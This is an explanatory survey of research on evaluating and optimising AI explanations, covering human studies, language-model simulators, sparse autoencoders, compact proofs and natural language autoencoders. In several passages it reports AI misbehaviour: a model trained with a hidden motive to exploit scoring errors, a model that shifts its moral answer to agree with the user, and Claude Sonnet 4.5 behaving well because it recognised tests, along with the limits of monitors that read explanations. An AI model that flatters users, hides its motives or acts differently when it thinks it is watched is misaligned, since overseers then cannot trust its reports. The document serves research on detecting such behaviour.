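Workload scales aim to measure the effort of processing an explanation. The NASA Task Load Index asks people to rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. In the grid and colour experiments, its scores were mostly only weakly related to the number of bits. A low score may mean that the explanation was easy or that the reader ignored it. In the food experiments, people who had to predict the AI's answer found the ingredient list more demanding. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people judging the food avoided that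 effort by accepting the AI's answer. If so, these people could have given the ingredient list a low workload score because they didn't read it.

### How well can decisions serve as the measure?

The obvious way to measure an explanation meant to improve decisions is by the quality of those decisions, but the benefit is usually small and therefore hard to detect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. People given an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help by about half a standard deviation, but better than people given only the prediction by just 0.09 standard deviations. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the latter difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

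Reliably detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations takes about 1,900 people in each group, so testing ten candidate explanations would take about 19,000. Some pairs of explanations surely differ by more than this average, but a designer doesn't know in advance which ones.

Haag left out studies that ask people to predict a model's output, because they aren't comparable with the others. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show whether explanations that help people predict a model also help them decide, which we would need to know to use prediction as an easier substitute.

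Better decisions don't necessarily show better understanding, either. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time alone and the AI is right 80% of the time. An explanation that persuades the person to always agree with the AI raises their accuracy to 80% without teaching them anything about how the AI works. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) argues that when incorrect explanations reduced people's accuracy in earlier experiments, they may have changed people's trust in the AI rather than their understanding of it. The paper calls for experiments that vary the correctness of explanations in controlled steps, on tasks where people can't succeed without using them.

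The score also depends on which cases are in the test. In the food experiment, showing similar meals worked better when the AI was wrong, and showing the ingredient list was perhaps slightly better when the AI was right. If those rates held, people would give more correct answers overall with the ingredient list once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. A designer who tested explanations with a very accurate AI could therefore choose the one that was worse at exposing the AI's mistakes.

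Averages can also hide differences between readers. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. Under-reliance matters too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review in which people relied on AI too little more often than too much. An objective that penalised only following bad advice would favour explanations that make people reject good advice.

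### Why optimising a flawed measure is worse than reporting it

Random error is as likely to lower a single explanation's score as to raise it, but the highest score among many is more likely to be too high, because an explanation can reach the top by being good or by being lucky. Suppose 500 explanations vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement adds independent random errors with the same standard deviation. The top explanation's score will be about 4.3 above average, but its true quality will be only about 2.15 above.

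This winner is disappointing but still much better than a typical explanation. Selection does more harm when the search can exploit the cause of the error. For example, reading time falls when an explanation is clear, but also when readers jump to a conclusion.

Suppose one explanation makes people check every condition, so they take 20 seconds and are right 95% of the time. Another suggests an obvious answer, so they take 8 seconds and are right in 98% of ordinary cases but only 20% of exceptional ones. If one case in ten is exceptional, people using the quick explanation are right 90% of the time. With a maximum of 60 seconds, Lage and colleagues' score would be 40 for the careful explanation and 52 for the quick one. The quick one would also pass a check that accuracy is above 85%, and readers might well say they found it easier.

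Reporting reading times alongside errors on exceptional cases would reveal the problem, but a search that uses only reading time would select the quick explanation. The more candidates it considers, the more likely it is to find an explanation with this problem. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, a search for the presentation that best helped people predict the model would have selected the two-feature formula, even though showing a formula made people worse at correcting a large error. In a more extreme example, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, a search for the most trusted explanation would select misleading ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias.

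*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written to convince. The language model GPT-4o predicted people's incomes or whether students would pass a course and was right roughly 70% of the time. Each of 320 people saw its predictions alone or with explanations that were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People given neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its predictions. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong.

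Asking for extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without significantly increasing how often they followed the AI. A search for the explanation that people follow most would probably have chosen the neutral one, even though it did not measurably improve their decisions.

One safeguard is to require faithfulness separately, so that a good score can't make up for a false explanation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) recommends this to researchers who select explanations by how useful they are to a simulated reader, because usefulness alone could select explanations that mislead people. A second safeguard is to test the selected explanations on a measure that the search didn't use, with new readers and with cases where the model is wrong.

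Lage and colleagues' method can use scores other than reading time, including how well people detect errors. Measuring error detection throughout the search would require many participants, but a designer could search by reading time and then compare how well people detect the model's mistakes with the top two or three candidates. If those candidates differed as much as the visible and hidden formulas did in the fourth apartment experiment, about 115 people per candidate would be enough to detect the difference.

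## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Testing two or three finished candidates on people is practical, but training a model to write better explanations requires scores for thousands of explanations, and new scores each time the model changes. Many researchers therefore replace the human reader with a simulator, a language model that predicts another model's behaviour from an explanation. The small decision tree in the alien study did a similar job, but it could use only weights, while a language model can also use explanations in ordinary prose.

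### Predicting with and without the explanation

Suppose a language model has to judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. It answers yes and explains why. The researchers then choose a second patient who differs from the first in one or two respects, such as age. The simulator receives both descriptions and the model's answer for the first patient, and predicts the answer for the second. It then makes the same prediction with the explanation added. Finally, the researchers run the model on the second patient to see which predictions were right. The explanation's score is

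> accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose the simulator is right on 70 questions out of 100 without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 9 points, which is 30% of the 30 errors it made without explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this share the normalised simulatability gain. It is 1 if the explanations make every prediction right, and negative if they make the predictions less accurate overall. A stronger simulator that went from 90 to 93 would have the same normalised gain.

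Both scores are net figures. The 9 points could come from nine corrected predictions, or from fifteen corrected and six spoiled.

### Do models' explanations of themselves help?

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and which pedestrians a car should hit. Five simulators together made about 800,000 predictions. A person would need about 4,500 hours to make that many if each took 20 seconds.

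On average, every model's explanations helped. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, which removed between 11% and 36.5% of the errors.

Why the explanations helped is less clear. Without them, the simulators predicted change too often. When a model had given the same answer to both cases, they wrongly predicted a different answer 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the simulator. Explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. They may have revealed what the model relied on, or they may just have made the simulators more likely to predict the same answer for both cases.

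In another of the study's tests, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations removed more errors than the replacements did, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Judging by the same figures, though, another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

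The averages also hide some bad failures. For 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five simulators predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

The form of the explanation matters too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several forms on a reading test, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question about a passage and predicted its answer to another. The table shows how many more answers it predicted exactly with the explanation than without it.

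| Explanation | Gain in points, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted from the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the information it gave about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the simulator then correctly predicted that the model would decline to give a founding date. Information like this would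 help a simulator predict almost any competent model's answer, so a large gain in accuracy doesn't show that an explanation describes the particular model that wrote it.

### What happened when people took the same test

Hong and Roth also compared simulators with people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). They took yes-or-no questions of general knowledge and changed them in ways that resemble ordinary conversation, such as replacing "all" with "some", adding a relevant fact, or altering something the question took for granted. They also used changed questions written by language models. On average, explanations raised a weaker simulator's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15.

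The 28 human participants saw only GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700 and may be due to chance. But a gain as large as either simulator's would very probably have shown up in 700 predictions. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simulators could decline to predict and people had to guess. On one kind of question, the weaker simulator scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing, so unanswered questions probably counted as wrong. Some of the simulators' gain may therefore come from answering more often.

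The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion people could apply directly to the new question. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

The simulator's yes-or-no predictions matched people's on about 60% of the questions that people answered. Two random guessers would match on 50%. This looks like poor agreement, but we would need to know how often two people agree to be sure.

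### Training a model to be predictable

A simulator can score an explanation immediately, so researchers can use it to train the model that writes the explanations. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* with the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the main version of their method, they planted a hint in each question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The model answered each question with and without the hint. The simulator read the reasoning the model wrote with the hint and predicted its answer without the hint.

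If the simulator was right, the reasoning became a good example for training. If it was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning until the simulator predicted correctly, with a limit of ten attempts. Training then made the model more likely to produce the good examples and less likely to produce the bad ones. The method discourages a model from hiding that it followed a hint, but not from following it. After training, one model reasoned that a woman had been wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut. It then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that she had done nothing unacceptable.

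Before training, the simulator caught only 12% of the answers that depended on a hint in a dataset of logic problems. After training, it caught 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. The main result is a 35-point gain on a score that combines the two rates. The simulator had much more difficulty with hints against an answer, where the same score rose only from 53% to 57%.

The second version of the method used more general changes, such as asking which item is least instead of most likely. Hase and Potts selected questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed, so that the simulator couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. On these questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, whether or not the simulator saw the reasoning, rather than from better reasoning.

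Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, make this second route to predictability explicit. Their method can change a model's explanations to fit its behaviour, or its behaviour to fit its explanations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for a rule describing how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. They separately had the model respond to a request of that type. A jury of language models scored how well the response followed the rule, and that score was the reward.

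To test the rules, a different language model read each one and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Training changed only the explanations, and it raised the share of these requests that Llama refused from 36% to 92%. Llama still complied with 99% of the requests that the rules implied it would accept.

In the first attempts at this training, the model often drifted towards rules like "be safe", which fit almost any response and predict nothing. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for specific conditions in each rule, adding other rewards, and giving the jurors conflicting ethical outlooks, since a vague rule should divide such a jury more than a precise one. The training data also had to include requests the model would refuse. With Qwen3-8B, which refuses very little, a vague rule could score as well as a specific one.

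Training the behaviour instead cut the success rate of attempts to extract harmful responses from 15% to 0.5%. That may be a good reason to train the behaviour, but doing so changes the model that the explanation was supposed to describe.

### Explanations that helped weak simulators and misled strong ones

In both of these experiments, the explanations improved on tests scored by language models. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a result can depend on which language model makes the predictions. It describes a system that searches real conversations for odd behaviour and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

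The researchers trained two models to explain their own behaviour by imitating the reports of these investigations, without using a simulator's score as a reward. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change the models' behaviour in new conversations. The untrained models' explanations didn't help. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

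Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were confidently worded, specific and often wrong. The strongest simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so they had more accuracy to lose.

A separate test on the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, shows that an explanation can sound informative without being so. The user stated an opinion before asking for a moral judgement. The copy trained to write reports about its behaviour cited that opinion as a reason for its answer in 84% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. Another copy had been trained only to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit to a conversation would change its behaviour. Its training didn't include this test, but when asked whether removing the opinion would change its answer, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the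 opinion had made the difference and 9% of the cases where it hadn't. So the model could learn to predict its own behaviour, but learning to write reports about that behaviour did not have the same effect.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues, whose five simulators all gained from explanations on average, but the tasks were very different. Mayne and colleagues used short descriptions with a handful of features, while the cases here were long conversations in which many things might have caused the behaviour. Even on the short descriptions, the two strongest simulators gained only about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

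If the same explanation can raise one simulator's accuracy and lower another's, the choice of simulator determines whether training encourages or discourages that explanation. We don't know which of the two simulators a human reader would resemble.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

A simulator may also ignore the explanation and solve the problem itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026) studied this with models that classify texts, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The simulators had to predict each model's choice.

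In one condition, the simulators got only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations and no examples of the model's choices. They still scored above 70% on several datasets. The researchers had arranged for the model to be wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator also had to reproduce at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Perhaps the same texts are difficult for both the simulators and the model.

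Adding explanations changed few of the simulator's predictions, and the quality of the explanations seemed to make little difference. For a model that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed academic words that counted against the label. The simulator scored 71.2% with each method.

This could mean that the simulators bypassed the explanations, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may instead have contained little of use. Explanations made more difference for classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters.

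How much bypassing matters depends on the score. If researchers report only the simulator's accuracy with the explanation, they credit the explanation for what the simulator already knew. Subtracting the simulator's accuracy without the explanation corrects for this. But a simulator that already knows the answer has little to gain, so this score can make an explanation look useless when it might greatly help a person who doesn't know the subject.

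One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to work out what each label means. The team found that an explanation can then score well by revealing the label's meaning. They made an explanation consisting only of the hidden class name, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It contained no information about how the model recognises surgeons, yet it scored higher than every real method they tested.

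They recommend several controls:

- Include many cases where the model is wrong, since a simulator can't predict those just by knowing the right answer.
- Test a giveaway explanation like "surgeon" alongside the real ones. If it wins, the ranking is measuring the wrong thing.
- Use several simulators and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of the effects.
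- Choose tasks that are new or hard enough that the simulator can't easily solve them alone.

Swapping in another model's explanation is a useful further control because it shows how much of the gain is specific to the model. Researchers could also supply an explanation from an unrelated case. People who judged hotel reviews improved even when the highlighted words were random, and simulators might also improve with irrelevant explanations.

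### What a simulator's score leaves out

These controls test whether the simulator uses the explanation, but not whether a person could use it. A language model can refer back to every word of a long explanation, and it doesn't get tired or bored. If training rewards only correct predictions, the objective leaves out the reader's effort, which amounts to setting λ to zero.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a 60-word explanation raises a simulator's accuracy by 8 points and a 900-word one raises it by 11. Training on accuracy alone would favour the long one. If we deduct half a point for every 100 words, the short one scores 7.7 and the long one 6.5. The short one wins whenever the deduction exceeds about 0.36 points per 100 words. Somebody has to set the deduction by judging what a reader's time is worth, since simulators can't provide it.

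This kind of training may lengthen explanations. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewriting, the average length of the model's reasoning rose from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, it stayed at about 133 words and the results were better, so the extra length wasn't necessary.

Simulators don't always do better with more text. For one family of models, Mayne and colleagues compared the explanations written for users, which averaged 135 words, with the models' full reasoning, which averaged 722. The shorter explanations helped the simulators more. At 238 words per minute, a person would need about 34 seconds to read the explanation of a single decision and about three minutes to read the full reasoning.

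Length is only part of what makes an explanation hard to use. As we saw, newly defined concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did, and people were less accurate when a prediction required more arithmetic. A language model might handle both easily. Training against it could then favour explanations that are short but almost impossible for a person to use, such as one full of its own abbreviations or a formula with a dozen weights.

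### Could a limited simulator be more like a person?

One response is to limit what the simulator can read, remember and write. The simplest limit is a cap on the length of the explanation. A stricter one could remove the explanation before the question appears and let the simulator keep only a note of three or four items. Researchers could also limit how much reasoning the simulator writes out before it answers. Hase and Potts mostly used simulators that answered without written reasoning, though they did this for speed. In the alien study, some simulated readers got a total based on only two weights, but the evidence that this matched people under time pressure was weak.

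A smaller language model isn't a good substitute for such a budget. It can lack facts that most adults know and still refer back to a whole page of text. In the comparison with people, who gained hardly anything from explanations, the weaker simulator gained twice as much as the stronger one, so it was less like people in this important respect.

A budget should therefore come from data about people. Researchers could start with the earlier experiments on rule lists and arithmetic, adjusting the budget until the simulator makes more mistakes on the explanations that people find slow or difficult. They would then need to check the budget on new kinds of explanation. None of these studies set a simulator's limits in this way.

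Human validation would also have to test whether the simulator ranks explanations as people would, since its purpose is to help designers choose between them. A suitable study would take explanations with a wide range of simulator scores and measure how much each one helps people. It should record reading time and confidence as well as accuracy, and include explanations from the end of training, because those are most likely to exploit differences between the simulator and a person.

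Such a study can be small if the effects are large. Reliably detecting a gain of 10 percentage points takes about 350 predictions with the explanation and 350 without, by a standard calculation that starts from the 61% accuracy of Hong and Roth's participants. A gain of 2 points takes about 9,200 of each. Both figures assume independent predictions, so a study in which each person answers many questions would need more predictions.

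## What should explanations of a large model's internals optimise?

A simulator's score measures how well an explanation predicts a model's outputs, but two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained network computes between its input and its output. A language model stores its working state in long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number usually means nothing by itself. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a list of 768 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) at each stage of its calculation.

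The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a popular tool for making these lists readable. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary learned from data. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as legal language. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the texts in which it is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this labelling as the slowest and least reliable stage.

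In the standard version, training minimises

> reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

This applies the familiar objective to activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) explain in *Interpretability as Compression* that researchers use sparsity here as a proxy for how well people can understand the features, because human ratings are slow to collect and a training program can't calculate how to improve them.

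### Counting bits instead of features

A larger dictionary usually lets an SAE use fewer features at a time. A dictionary with a separate entry for every state the network has been in would make the features as sparse as possible, with only one active at a time, but it would explain nothing.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore propose to minimise description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone who already has the dictionary. If n features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost is at most about

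> n × (log₂ D + B)

where log₂ D is the number of bits needed to say which feature is active. At 8 bits per strength, 20 active features from a dictionary of 16,384 cost 20 × (14 + 8) = 440 bits. Using 21 features from a dictionary of 1,024 costs 21 × (10 + 8) = 378 bits. The second description is shorter, although it has one more active feature.

For GPT-2, a published SAE with 25,000 features, about 65 of them active at a time, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. This comparison slightly favours the SAE, because it recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations. As an extreme case, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and report that it needs 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006; they seem to have multiplied two bit counts instead of adding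 them. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin.

Even this result depends on the size of the imagined dictionary. If the dictionary contained only the billion states that occurred in some dataset, pointing to one of them would take 30 bits, so this useless dictionary would score far better than the SAE. The formula omits the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which would rule this one out. Sending a billion entries for a billion tokens adds 5,376 bits per token, while sending the SAE's 25,000 entries adds about 0.13. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the dictionary in their definition, then drop it because its share becomes negligible in a large dataset. That is reasonable only if the dictionary stays the same size as the dataset grows.

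Minimising description length also helps with feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries divide one concept among many features. For example, researchers have found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Suppose two concepts each occur in half of all texts, independently of each other. With one feature for each concept, an average of one feature is active per text, and recording which are present takes 2 bits. Adding a third feature for "both together" lowers the average to 0.75 but raises the description length to about 2.4 bits. If the concepts nearly always occur together, with both in 45% of texts and each alone in 5%, the third feature is worth adding because it reduces the description length from 2 bits to about 1.6. Minimising the number of active features would add the third feature in both cases.

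In an experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries contained dots and small fragments, while the widest contained nearly whole digits that resembled examples from the data. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. These strokes are plausible building blocks, but the researchers judged this by looking at the pictures and didn't test whether the strokes helped other people understand anything.

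Bits are a doubtful measure of a reader's effort. When the dictionary grows from 1,024 to 16,384 entries, the formula adds 4 bits per active feature, although the label "legal language" takes no longer to read. Those 4 bits also understate the work of labelling all the entries, which grows 16-fold. In the heat-map experiments, too, the number of bits was mostly a poor guide to workload.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also require each feature to make sense on its own, so that anyone who understands each one can understand several together. Counting bits doesn't measure this. A dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to study. The requirement fits cognitive load theory.

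### How useful are sparse autoencoders?

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they progressed more slowly than they could have because they judged SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity. Better designs reduced the error at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

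They learned more from trying to use SAEs on practical tasks. For example, they expected a classifier built on a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. But they found SAEs useful for discovering things about a model that nobody had thought to look for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experience at Anthropic. AI agents had to find the hidden motive of a model trained to exploit errors in how another model scored its answers. SAEs didn't reliably help. The SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still describes SAEs as a valuable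 tool, and they take much less compute to run than the method that did better in this test. The evidence supports using SAEs to look for leads, but not treating low error and high sparsity as a sign that people understand the model.

### Valuing an explanation by the proof it allows

If we understand how a model works, we should be able to prove things about it without testing every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to measure the quality of explanations. They use an explanation to write a program that examines the model's weights and calculates an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation should let the program guarantee a higher accuracy with less computation.

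They tried this on 151 small networks trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences. They studied one of the networks and found that it gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each increase of 1, and then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts can check far fewer cases and assume the worst case for the rest.

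| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The first step makes the proof about four million times shorter and loses less than 5 percentage points. The next makes it another 16 times shorter but loses another 25 points. As with the rate-distortion curves described earlier, each further reduction in length loses more.

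A mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the proof assumes the worst case for anything left unchecked. This is an advantage over measures that reward convincing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, and that researchers can use it to compare explanations found in other ways.

But the proof is simple only for a computer, since no person could follow 34 million operations. People can read the idea behind the proof, which is that the network weights large numbers heavily and copies the one with the most weight, but the method doesn't measure how hard that idea is to understand. The method has also been difficult to extend. Networks contain small terms in which no one has recognised any structure. A proof has to cover the case where these terms combine in the most harmful way, so the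 guarantee can become worthless even if their actual effect is small.

An explanation with guaranteed accuracy may also fail to describe the model's own method. For example, someone could explain the same network as comparing the numbers in pairs and passing on the winners, and this would predict its outputs almost perfectly. It would not meet Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi's 2025 definition of explanatory faithfulness, under which an explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts match the network's activations at the corresponding layers. This definition is stricter than most of the measures of faithfulness described earlier, which are based only on outputs. A trade-off is still needed, because a complete copy of the network would satisfy the definition perfectly.

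### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, has dropped the requirement that people be able to read the explanations. Its researchers want algorithms to find explanations of a network's behaviour and other algorithms to use them, so the explanations could be as large as the network. Of Suzuki and Wang's four conditions, they give up only the one that an explanation be short enough to read.

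They also relax the demand for proof, which helps with the terms that have no recognised structure. Suppose each of 100 unexplained parts of a network can push its output up or down by 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100. But if the pushes are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 10. The Center's researchers would assume that the parts are unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise, which they call the presumption of independence. The result is an estimate that new information can overturn.

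One intended use of these explanations is to detect when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. A model that monitors a factory might normally report "no fault" because the machines are working. If it gave the same report because someone had tampered with a sensor, the usual explanation would no longer account for the output, and a program could raise an alarm. Another intended use is to estimate the probability of a harmful output that is too rare to appear in tests.

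Neither use requires anyone to read the explanation, so it makes sense not to optimise it for readability. But the people who receive the alarm need to know what went wrong to decide whether to shut down the factory. They also can't check the explanation by reading it, so their confidence in the alarm would have to come from the theory and from tests of the algorithm.

### Should researchers measure progress on proxy tasks?

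In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues recommend measuring progress on proxy tasks, which have clear results and stand in for a larger goal, in this case making advanced AI safe. They suggest checking a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince you that you were closer to the goal.

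Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had nothing close to a complete explanation of the model, but what they found was enough to make the test more realistic.

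One objection is that a proxy becomes a worse measure of its goal once people optimise it. For example, a technique that hides the signs of a test from one model might work only on the tests its developers used. Critics also worry that a field that selects projects by their measurable benefit in the next few years might never reach a deep theory of how networks work. Newton, for instance, could not have planned his work on mechanics around its eventual uses.

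Supporters of the change reply that most progress comes from incremental work, and that partial understanding may greatly reduce risks even without a complete theory. Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious research to stop. They also accept curiosity-driven projects, but think these should begin in a setting that is likely to be useful and should eventually be tested.

The history of SAEs supports the case for proxy tasks. Reconstruction error and sparsity were already proxies, so researchers would have relied on proxies even without proxy tasks. They optimised both for months without learning whether the resulting features were useful. The same history also supports the critics' warning about drift, because a low reconstruction error once seemed like an obvious sign of progress. Researchers can reduce that risk by testing a finished method on tasks they didn't use to develop it. This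 doesn't address the worry that deep theories may offer nothing to test for years.

Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Alongside basic research, it now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more.

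### Readable text that may be invented

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce the kind of explanation this work seems to need. They replace the SAE's dictionary with ordinary prose. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared difference between the original activation and the reconstruction.

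Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. The two models could develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries in which Claude guessed what a language model would use to predict the next words of a passage. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from where it began, and kept each explanation below about 500 tokens. The initial training, the penalty and the length limit control the reader's effort, but the method doesn't measure that effort.

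This worked fairly well. After the training on summaries, the reconstructions captured 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

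The explanations have helped find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's text repeatedly referred to Russian well before the answer began, as though the user spoke Russian. The team then searched the training data for a cause and found questions that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. In the hidden-motive test, agents with an NLA could find the motive without access to the training data, which agents with SAEs didn't reliably do.

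The same texts contain many false statements. One explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about a passage's general theme were more often correct than those about names or quotations. Researchers could check these statements against the passage, but they can't do that for a statement about something a model has concluded and not written down, which is the kind they most need an NLA for.

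The team used indirect evidence to check whether the model suspected it was being tested. The NLA's text showed signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it in writing. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. This is good evidence that the text reflects something real, though it doesn't show that any particular sentence is true.

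### Why reconstruction allows false details

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces the problem to the objective. Reconstruction measures whether the text contains enough information to recover the activation, and nothing penalises a false detail that leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A false detail might even help, since the name of the wrong Korean king, for example, still indicates that the passage is about Korean history.

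*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that an explanation can be excellent for identifying the right activation but nearly useless for checking a detail. A monitoring model used the NLA's text to choose between a true account of an activation and a rival account. When the rival described a different activation, the monitor chose the true account in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four false claims, the monitor chose the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

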